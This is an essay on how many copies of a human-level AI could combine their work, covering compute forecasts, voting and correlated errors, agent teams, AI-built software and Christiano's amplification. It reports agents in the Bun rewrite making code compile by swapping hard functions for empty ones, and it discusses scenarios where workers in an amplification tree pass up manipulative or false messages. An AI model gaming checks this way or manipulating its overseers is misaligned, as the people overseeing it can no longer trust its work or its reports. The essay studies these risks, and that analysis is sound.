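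Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for raw arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of running models at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. Companies have used much of that saving to build better models. If models stopped improving at human quality, companies could spend all of it on more copies or faster ones.

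### Speed or number

An operator can use the same hardware to run more copies or to run each copy faster. Dean gives an example with 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expects in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion weights. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. The weights take up 5 terabytes, he reserves 1.8 for other purposes, and the remaining 11 hold the caches of 440 copies, at 25 gigabytes each. To generate one token for every copy, the chip reads the weights once and all 440 caches, a total of 16 terabytes. It reads 720 terabytes per second, so each copy generates 45 tokens per second.

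To make each copy faster, the operator can spread one set of weights over ten chips and let only ten copies share it. Together the chips read 7,200 terabytes per second, and each token requires reading only 5.3 terabytes, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens per second. With this arrangement, the 1,000 chips can run only 1,000 copies.

| Use of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Times human thinking, at Dean's rate | Equivalent number of people thinking without a break |
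|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as possible | 440,000 | 45 | 4 | 1.7 million |
| Dean's average for early 2027 | 75,000 | 230 | 20 | 1.5 million |
| As fast as practical | 1,000 | 1,350 | 117 | 120,000 |

Running the copies at 20 times human speed instead of 4 reduces the total amount of thinking by only about an eighth, because the chips still share each reading of the weights among hundreds of copies. Going from 20 to 117 times reduces it by more than nine tenths, because only ten copies share each reading. The delays between chips that Dean leaves out would make the loss from higher speed even larger.

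He forecasts that in early 2027 a leading company as a whole will run 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. A copy that runs all year (8,760 hours) at this speed does 175,200 hours of thinking. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is about 88 work-years. All 300,000 copies together would do about 26 million work-years in a year.

Dean's summary gives a higher figure of about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, still on 6% of the company's computing power. They would do 219 million work-years of work per year, more than all employed people in the United States do. His detailed table for the same quarter lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, or 37 times human speed, which comes to about 98 million work-years per year.

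The figure of 26 million work-years is the better guide to the capped imitator, because Dean puts the model's ability in early 2027 at roughly that of a median human researcher. The two later figures don't suit it, because they assume that AI researchers become superhuman during 2027 and shrink the model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion.

Dean's hardware forecast has held up fairly well so far. He expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a count of more than 15 million in January 2026.

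In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects numbers of similar size. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for the AI to use all that speed. He says the number of instances matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. He also compares the population of instances to a country of 50 million people who can take ten cognitive actions for every one we take.

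The AI Amodei describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so only its speed and numbers carry over to the capped imitator. Two million copies at 10 times human speed think as much as 20 million people, and at 100 times they think as much as 200 million. But chips that can run two million copies at 10 times human speed usually can't run that many at 100 times. On Dean's hardware, running copies at 117 times human speed would mean giving up nearly all of the copies.

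### What the counts leave out

Epoch AI warns that its 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million employees, because there are many tasks GPT-5 can't do at any price. GPT-5 is cheap on the tasks it can do. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of a software engineer's debugging costs $50 to $100, while the model's tokens for the same task cost $1 to $10. If an imitator can do nine tenths of a job, a million copies can't replace a million employees, because people still have to do the remaining tenth of each job.

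The number of copies also depends on how much context each one needs. Dean's 440,000 copies have an average context of 20,000 tokens, which at his rate holds about half an hour of human thinking. If each copy needed the 262,000 tokens that Epoch AI assumes in its index of chips, or a little over six hours of thinking, its cache would take 13 times as much memory. The 1,000 chips could then run only about 34,000 copies. Context length matters most for a frozen imitator working on a long project.

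Long reasoning also lowers the number of copies that could run, since each piece of work takes more tokens. Judging by the METR tasks, GPT-5 seems to need between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as Epoch AI estimates for human thinking, and future models may need more or fewer.

Finally, chips have other uses. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leading company spends only 6% of its computing power on running AI researchers, compared with 35% on research experiments, 22% on generating training data, 20% on training and 13% on customers. Dean keeps the researchers' share small because he expects experiments to become the scarcer resource, so more researchers would only leave each of them with less computing power for experiments.

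Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. At that share, the three companies together could run 7 to 51 million of the 33 to 171 million agents. Their share might grow, however, because a company whose copies could do any remote job would earn more from a rented chip than most other customers could, and it could outbid them as their contracts ran out.

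## What many copies add when they work on the same problem

The counts above show how much separate work a population of copies could do. But often the work is one hard problem, such as finding a proof or building a large program. Copies can each attempt the whole problem, vote on the answer, or divide the work among themselves.

### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

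1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give 99.3%. If the chance is one in 10,000, it takes 50,000 attempts to reach 99.3%. An expert with those odds would in practice never solve the problem, but a company with 50,000 copies of that expert probably would, even though no copy thinks better than the expert. This works only if the copies' attempts differ, so the company can't use low-temperature sampling, which would make them all write much the same thing.

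Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They had a DeepSeek coding model repeatedly attempt SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system of the time fixed 43% in a single attempt.

If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing every bug, 20 attempts would have fixed 97% of them. It fixed only 56% after 250 attempts because its chances varied widely, from good on some bugs to almost none on others. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that any such variation makes the share solved lower than the formula gives for the average chance. More attempts don't help on a problem the model has no chance of solving.

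A correct attempt is also of little use unless someone can recognise it. A person who receives 250 business plans, two of them excellent, still has to work out which two. With bug fixes, the project's own tests can identify one that works. Bay and Yearick list a few other cases, such as a proof that software can check or a numerical answer that somebody already knows, and point out that most fields have nothing comparable.

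The check has to be very accurate when successes are rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the check passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 10 are right and about 100 are wrong but pass, so more than nine in ten of the accepted answers are wrong. Running more copies doesn't change that proportion.

### Majority votes

When nobody can check the answers, the copies can vote. If three independent voters are each right 90% of the time, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives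 the example of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when they split eight to six.

Voting lowers accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. When a question has many possible answers, the right one has to be the most common to win, but it doesn't need more than half the votes. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one, the chance that a vote picks the right answer approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

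Adding copies to a vote can therefore first help and then hurt on a test with both easy and hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) traces this pattern to earlier research on language models. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the other half. One copy scores 55%. A vote among eleven copies scores 58%, the highest score possible with any number of copies. With 101 copies the score falls to 51%, because the vote gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong.

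All of these figures depend on voters making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the three voters who are right 90% of the time learned half of the subject from the same textbook and always give the same answer on that half. Voting doesn't help on that half, so their accuracy is 90% there, 97.2% on the other half, and 93.6% overall. Even an unlimited number of such voters would reach only 95%.

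Statisticians measure this dependence by the correlation ρ between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters are always wrong together. In the textbook example it is 0.5. A group of n correlated voters gives as steady a result as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count for about ten independent ones, and at 0.5 no group counts for more than two. *Odds Law* (2026) adds that a large enough vote still finds the truth if the shared influence only makes the voters less reliable and never pushes them below an even chance on any question. If the influence makes most voters wrong on a question, the vote gets that question wrong however many voters there are.

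### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one 33% of the time by chance, but they did so 60% of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more of the same mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

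*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that training them to follow instructions strengthens the trend. A pure imitator doesn't get that training, so its errors might overlap less than these measurements suggest.

Measurements from 2026 show much the same problem in newer models and other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a frontier model and an open one was only 0.07, but the open models were less accurate. By the formula, voters with a correlation of 0.42 are never worth more than 2.4 independent ones, however many there are. Similarly, *Nine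 Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was worth about two independent votes.

Human forecasters' errors overlap less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

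A majority vote can lose its whole advantage when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, so someone who could recognise the right answer could have done far better than the vote.

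Even someone who could always recognize a right answer would sometimes have none to choose. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, ranging from the strongest of mid-2026 to small open ones. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems. If each model had failed half the time and their errors had been independent, they would all have failed together on about one problem in 10^20. Seventeen cases are too few to give a precise rate of shared failure, which Chen puts at between 3% and 8%. On the 330 problems, neither voting nor perfect selection from the 67 answers could have scored above 94.8%.

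Copies of one model are the extreme case because they have the same weights. Their random slips are still independent. Bay and Yearick report that, on any given problem, one attempt's success barely predicts the next one's. But every copy gives each answer the same probability, so they all have the same most common answer. A vote among them therefore removes the slips but not the misconceptions. The result settles within a few dozen attempts, and the remaining thousands of copies add nothing. In the earlier example of the doctors, a vote among copies of their imitator would do no better than low-temperature sampling from a single copy.

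Giving the copies different information can help. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify speakers at city council meetings. All three use the same model, but each receives different examples or a different stretch of the recording. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were ones the other two did not make, and a majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. An operator could have one imitator play experts with different training, though nobody has shown that the imitated experts' errors would differ as much as the real experts' do. Using another developer's model does not guarantee different errors either. In the fact-checking experiment of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared just as many errors with the original.

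### Teams that divide the work

Agents in a team do different parts of a job, so their errors affect how the parts fit together more than they affect a vote. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Google, compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models and six kinds of task in 260 combinations. Some teams had a coordinator, some discussed the task among themselves, some had a coordinator and also discussed the task, and some worked separately before a final step pasted their results together. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

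Teams did best on financial analysis. A single agent completed 35% of these tasks, while a team with a coordinator completed 63%. One agent could read a company's filings while another followed news about regulation and a third looked at the company's operations. The coordinator then combined their findings.

Groups of agents did worst on planning tasks in Minecraft, where a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, the best kind of team 35%, and agents working separately 17%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Because each step depended on the one before, the extra agents mainly used up the budget by sending messages.

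Averaged over all tasks and types of team, the gain was almost exactly zero. Teams tended to do slightly worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. These averages understate the gain for an owner with spare chips, because a fixed budget forces each member of a team to think less than the lone agent did. An owner with 100,000 idle copies could give every agent as much time as it needed. That would remove some of the losses, but three agents still couldn't carry out three consecutive steps any sooner than one could.

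Larger teams also have more to coordinate. Eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to talk, and 64 agents form 2,016. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent in web development tasks. In larger teams, coordination took up more of the effort, and each extra agent contributed less.

### A C compiler by sixteen agents

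Two software projects in 2026 used larger teams and mostly avoided such conversations, because the agents worked on shared files. In February, an Anthropic researcher had sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, using just under $20,000 of computing. The compiler can compile the kernel of the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

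The sixteen agents wrote 140 million tokens. At Dean's rate for human thinking, that is about 3,400 hours of thought, or 1.7 working years. If all sixteen ran for the full two weeks, each averaged about 7 tokens per second, slower than Dean's rate. They presumably spent much of their time waiting for tests and other programs.

The work was easy to divide at first because a compiler has to pass thousands of separate tests. Each agent picked a failing test, created a small text file to claim it, fixed the problem and merged the fix into the shared code. It then started a new session with an empty context. There were nearly 2,000 sessions, and at Dean's rate each averaged under two hours of human thinking. The frozen imitator has the same problem of subjective days without memory, but it did little harm here because the code and the agents' notes held most of what the next session needed.

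Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. To get around this, Carlini used GCC, a long-established compiler written by people. His new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the agents' compiler, and the agents could then narrow down which ones. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files.

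The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini chose the goal and parts of the design, found and wrote tests, and changed the tests when the agents went wrong. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks to block such changes. He says most of his effort went into the tests and feedback, and that the agents would have solved the wrong problem if the tests had been poor.

More agents could not make up for the limits of each one. The compiler produces code that runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because the model could not make the compiler's output for that stage small enough. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults and mostly failed. He has given every model in the series the same project, and the compiler built by the previous one, Opus 4.5,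 could not compile any large real program. The progress from there to compiling Linux came mostly from a better model, and part of that improvement may have come from reinforcement learning, which the capped imitator doesn't have.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). According to Willison's summary (2026), Lattner was generally impressed but concluded that design and judgement matter more when AI automates coding.

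### Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In May 2026 its creator moved it from Zig to Rust, a language that catches many memory errors automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he ran about 50 automated workflows over eleven days, with up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. The copies translated 535,496 lines of Zig, and the new version passed the full test suite on every platform before he merged it. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5 and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account is not independent. But Willison found what appears to be the new version inside his copy of Claude Code.

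Different copies could translate different files because the old program was already split into 1,448 files and Sumner chose a close translation over a new design. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The two reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that translation took about two days, after which nothing worked. The agents spent most of the remaining time fixing errors. The Rust compiler listed about 16,000, which the workflow sorted by section of the program and divided among the 64 copies. The agents then turned to Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so it worked on the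 Rust version without changes.

Sumner set the strategy. He spent three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, tried the process on three files, and then watched the workflows for most of the eleven days. When copies undid one another's work, he banned the commands responsible. When they got the program to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, he told the reviewers to reject these workarounds. He also read much of the code himself and made sure the tests were really running.

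He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. At Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens of thinking per working day, and 250 working days a year, they would have used 180 million tokens. The agents wrote 690 million, at a total cost of around $165,000. They used nearly four times as many tokens as the engineers would have, which is near the low end of the range of 3 to 33 that GPT-5's results on METR's tasks imply.

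Nineteen known faults got past the writers, the reviewers and the tests before people found and fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently in each. Reviewers with the same weights as the writer are likely to misread such code in the same way, although human reviewers might have missed these faults too.

### When numbers are enough

Many copies can substitute for better individual thinking when a job splits into parts that each copy can do and there is a reliable way to check each part. In both software projects, people had already supplied that check through existing tests, GCC and the original Bun. Neither project needed an idea that would have surprised a good engineer. The same approach suits writing formal proofs, searching for security holes and translating old software. Many capped imitators could do a great deal of this work if each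 were as good as a competent engineer and could stay on task for hours.

Checks along the way matter more than the number of copies. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a copy gets each step right 10% of the time. A full attempt succeeds once in 10^20 tries, which is too rare for any population of copies. If a test can confirm each step before the next one starts, the copies need about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. With 100 copies trying at once, nearly every step succeeds in the first round. The 20 rounds still have to happen in order, so more copies would hardly shorten the work. Amplification is meant to provide intermediate steps that can be checked for problems that don't come with them.

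Adding copies helps much less with questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a new policy will work. Copies can gather more evidence and suggest more options, and a vote will remove careless mistakes. But after a few dozen votes, further votes don't improve the answer, and agreement among a million copies is hardly better evidence than agreement among a hundred.

Some problems fall in between because the answer is easy to check but very hard to think of. In the 19th century, the leading explanation for the drift in Mercury's orbit was an unseen planet near the Sun, and a vote among a million copies of a good astronomer would probably have chosen it. But anyone who wrote down general relativity could have checked it against the known drift. A few million copies of an ordinary physicist would probably have found the theory if each had one chance in a million of doing so, but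 no number of copies would have been enough if the chance was zero.

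## Amplification: building a stronger system from limited workers

Amplification breaks a question too hard for a worker into several easier ones and combines the answers. Companies and universities have always worked this way. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, turned it into a method for training AI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is meant for tasks such as designing a transit system, where no person can demonstrate the best answer and judging how good an answer was takes years.

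### The training loop

The method needs a person, H, and a model, X, that answers questions. At first X answers at random. One round of training has five steps:

1. H reads a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion.
3. H reads that answer and asks more subquestions, up to a fixed number, and then answers the original question.
4. After many such questions, engineers train X to give H's final answers straight away, without the subquestions.
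5. The next round begins with the improved X.

Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification. Step 4 is distillation, which means training a single fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower amplified system. In short:

next X = Distil(Amplify(H, current X))

In the first round X's answers are useless, so X learns only what H can answer alone. After that, H can give X the simple questions and answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer too. A person couldn't write all the training examples needed, so Christiano and colleagues train another model to predict what H would ask and answer, and use it to produce most of them.

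The simplest version is imitative amplification, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that model. The model still learns by imitation, but the person it imitates can delegate work to it.

One of the 2018 experiments is equivalent to tracking a card through repeated shuffles. Suppose a machine always shuffles 64 cards in the same way. H can look up where one shuffle sends a card, but has to say where the card will be after up to 63 shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, H asks X where it will be after 10, then asks where a card in that position will be after 10 more. For an odd number, H also looks up one extra shuffle at the end, so no question takes H more than three steps. In the first round, X learns the answers for two and three shuffles, which H can find by lookup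 alone. The second round covers four to seven shuffles, and the fifth covers 32 to 63.

Christiano and colleagues trained models on five puzzles of this kind. The models learned nearly as fast as models trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed H to act only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle. However, H was a short program that the researchers wrote by hand, and they acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can divide up real problems.

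The loop resembles the way AlphaZero learned Go, with H and the copies of X in place of AlphaZero's search for better moves. But the rules of Go determine who won, and that result tests whether AlphaZero's moves were good. In amplification, the only standard is H's judgement of how to question the copies and combine their answers.

### A tree of people consulting copies of themselves

This training approximates an ideal that Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit.

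Suppose a city asks Hugh whether to build a tram line or a busway, and each copy of Hugh has one day to work. Hugh can't settle this in a day, so he asks three questions. What would each option cost over thirty years? How many trips would people take on each? What could go wrong?

The copy who receives the cost question can't answer it in a day either. He asks how much similar lines cost to build per kilometre and to run each year. The copies below him look these up and report $50 million per kilometre and $10 million a year for trams, and $20 million per kilometre and $15 million a year for busways. The route is 12 kilometres long, so he calculates that over 30 years the tram would cost $900 million and the busway $690 million, and reports a difference of $210 million.

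Another copy reports that the tram would carry four million more trips a year than the buses, or 120 million over thirty years. If nothing serious could go wrong with either, Hugh now has to decide whether an extra trip is worth $1.75 to the city, which he can do in an afternoon. The copy who looked up the price of tram lines didn't need to know that anyone was comparing trams with buses.

The subquestions have to get easier at each level. If Hugh passed every question on unchanged, there would be an endless chain of Hughs and none of them would do any work. If the questions went round in a circle, several different answers would satisfy the definition of HCH.

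A commenter asked Christiano what a tree of workers could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could pass on references to material they hadn't read. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

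Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion working days, or 4.4 million work-years. The 300,000 fast copies that Dean forecasts for early 2027 could do that much work in about two months. If Christiano's guess is right, the computing power for it should soon be available. The harder problem is whether one copy's day of work can help the next copy.

### What becomes of the quality ceiling

A person or an imitation of one takes each step in the tree, so each step is of human quality, but the tree as a whole can answer questions that no person could answer in a lifetime. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he believes that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person had only a short time. If some important ideas are out of reach of any amount of human thought, as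 Vinge's sped-up dog suggests, a tree of humans won't find them either.

The distilled model gives in one quick answer what took the tree thousands of steps. An expert who did that would seem far cleverer than any colleague. So distillation can produce a model that exceeds the quality ceiling, while amplification only gets better results from workers who remain under it.

The distilled model might not reason in human steps either, because training compares only its final answers with the tree's. Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't follow the tree's division of the problem and may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They see this as an advantage, because dividing an interesting problem into separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it all at once. But although the training answers were produced in steps of human quality, the distilled model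 may not produce its own answers that way.

Distillation won't always work. A large enough tree of clerks could find the prime factors of a 20-digit number by trying every possible divisor. A model that has to answer at once could learn to do the same only if there were a quick enough shortcut, and nobody knows one for numbers of that size. The tree has to redo the work for each new question of this kind.

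Where distillation works, each round trains the workers' findings into the model's weights, which was not possible with the frozen imitator, so the next round doesn't have to rely on notes. But by Byrnes's reasoning, a model that learned this way would no longer be a pure imitation of a person, so the case for trusting it would also have to rest on the training loop.

### How errors build up

Even a small error rate can ruin a long chain of work. If every step has to be right and a worker gets each one right 99.9% of the time, a job of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). A job of 10,000 steps succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, and one of a million steps almost never succeeds. A tree with a billion workers would produce about a thousand mistakes even if each worker had only a one-in-a-million chance of making one.

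The remedy is to check each step before the next one begins. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575. Given the whole puzzle, the leading reasoning models of mid-2025 usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

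MAKER, the system that Meyerson and colleagues built, makes separate calls to a language model for each move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Several calls vote on each move, and MAKER accepts an answer once it is a set number of votes ahead of every other. It then passes the accepted move and position to the calls for the next move.

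If the right answer has probability p and has a single rival, the rival wins with a probability of about ((1 − p)/p)^k, where k is the required lead. With p at 99.9%, this gives:

| Required lead | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no check) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

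A billion moves would need a lead of only four votes. The calls that vote on a move can run at the same time, so voting hardly slows the work.

This works only if the workers vote often enough. If each worker made 10,000 moves before a vote, nearly every attempt would contain a mistake, and two workers would rarely agree on a complete sequence. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of a reliable result grows exponentially with the number of steps each worker takes between votes.

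They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length as the leading models do, and required a lead of three votes. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About 0.1% of short responses were wrong, compared with about 10% of those longer than about 700 tokens. When the researchers repaired badly formatted responses instead of discarding them, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often, which suggests that a model producing such responses tends to repeat the same mistake. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

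GPT-4.1 mini was trained by more than pure imitation, but each move is so simple that a capped imitator would probably do as well. A few lines of code could also solve the puzzle. The harder part is finding the strategy, which Meyerson and colleagues deliberately put in every prompt to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. MAKER therefore shows that unreliable workers can carry out a very long plan reliably, but not that they can come up with one.

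Most real projects tolerate small errors better than the puzzle does. If a copy's estimate of the tram's cost were 2% too high, Hugh would probably still make the same choice. But real projects are more vulnerable to omissions. If nobody thought to ask whether the ground along the route could support a tram, votes on the other questions wouldn't reveal that this one was missing. Voting also fails on any step where most copies share a misconception, as it does for whole answers.

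### Workers who live for one day

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a detailed criticism of Christiano's approach, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky asked how workers who each last a day could discover anything that takes longer than a day to understand. As he understood the plan, the workers had to be short-lived because nobody could collect enough training examples if each example took a person a month to produce.

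Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. It uses the curvature of the error, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights change, without calculating the Hessian, the enormous table of numbers that describes the curvature in full. He chose this method because he could think of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use it in an engineering design. The workers in his example are clever but know only arithmetic in the morning. By evening they can understand algebra, but then their time runs out, and the next worker starts again from arithmetic.

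Distillation doesn't solve this. X can come to know more than H, but it learns only from answers that H and earlier versions of X have put together, so they have to assemble the first correct answers about calculus without knowing any calculus. Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra raises the same difficulty, but the limit there is the number of layers in a network instead of the length of a day.

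Christiano replied that an obvious way to settle the matter was to run the experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he wanted to find simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He thought amplification could do tasks that seemed to him even harder than inventing Yudkowsky's method, though he wasn't sure Yudkowsky would agree that they were harder.

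Yudkowsky could see one way for such workers to succeed. They could follow written rules that together made up an intelligent program they didn't understand. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who speaks only English answers letters in Chinese by following instructions for handling the symbols. Yudkowsky used the name "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for an arrangement Christiano had described, in which workers passed messages to one another while none of them had any idea of the whole.

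This objection to what amplification can achieve concedes a good deal. A bureaucracy that ran an intelligent program would be as capable as the program, however limited its clerks were. It would be slow, but fast copies could make up for some of that. It would still be an open question who wrote the rules. MAKER is a small bureaucracy of this kind. Each call moves one disk without needing information about how far along the puzzle is, and people supplied the rules.

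Yudkowsky worried more about safety. A system made entirely of well-meaning workers can still do terrible things if they don't understand its purpose, because their good intentions then have no influence on what it does. A clerk who doesn't understand Hessian-free optimisation, for example, can't tell whether the bureaucracy is using it for good or for harm.

Christiano said he had never relied on the principle that good parts make a good whole. He thought systems become dangerous when something in them searches hard for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak workers that do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding a dangerous search, and repeat. But Yudkowsky had warned that the workers might set up such a search themselves. For example, they might keep generating proposals until they approved one, and end up with whichever was best at manipulating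 them. Christiano agreed that this would bring back the original problem. He thought their real disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided up, and he hoped tests on simple tasks would resolve it.

I find Yudkowsky more convincing on safety than on ability. In his reply, Christiano describes what a safe combination would have to be like, but not how the workers could recognise one. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, describes how a tree could go wrong without anyone setting up a search. A worker near the bottom ignores the question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Each reader passes the message on if it seems convincing. In a tree of a billion workers, many such messages are sent up, and the one that reaches the top may be the most persuasive, whether or not it is true.

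### Tests with people

The research organisation Ought tried out these ideas with human workers. It called the subject factored cognition, which means dividing a difficult question into small pieces for workers who don't know the wider context (Ought, 2018). Ought built a web app called Mosaic, in which people answer a question by asking further questions, as in HCH. It also started a project called Relay to see how people would divide up a problem if they didn't have to use questions and answers.

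In Relay, each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone new to the problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require programming, and one programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

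The poor result may partly reflect how little time the relays had. The 48 hours of work were spread over 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, and fifteen of the problems never had more than five players, or 50 minutes of work. Many relays therefore stopped before a programmer working alone would have finished. The volunteers also had little practice, and Ought didn't give the same problems to a comparison group of people working alone. The organisers concluded only that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient.

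The longest relay had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours and made substantial progress. It failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code, which no player found in their ten minutes. One player recalled opening a ten-page document and needing the whole turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

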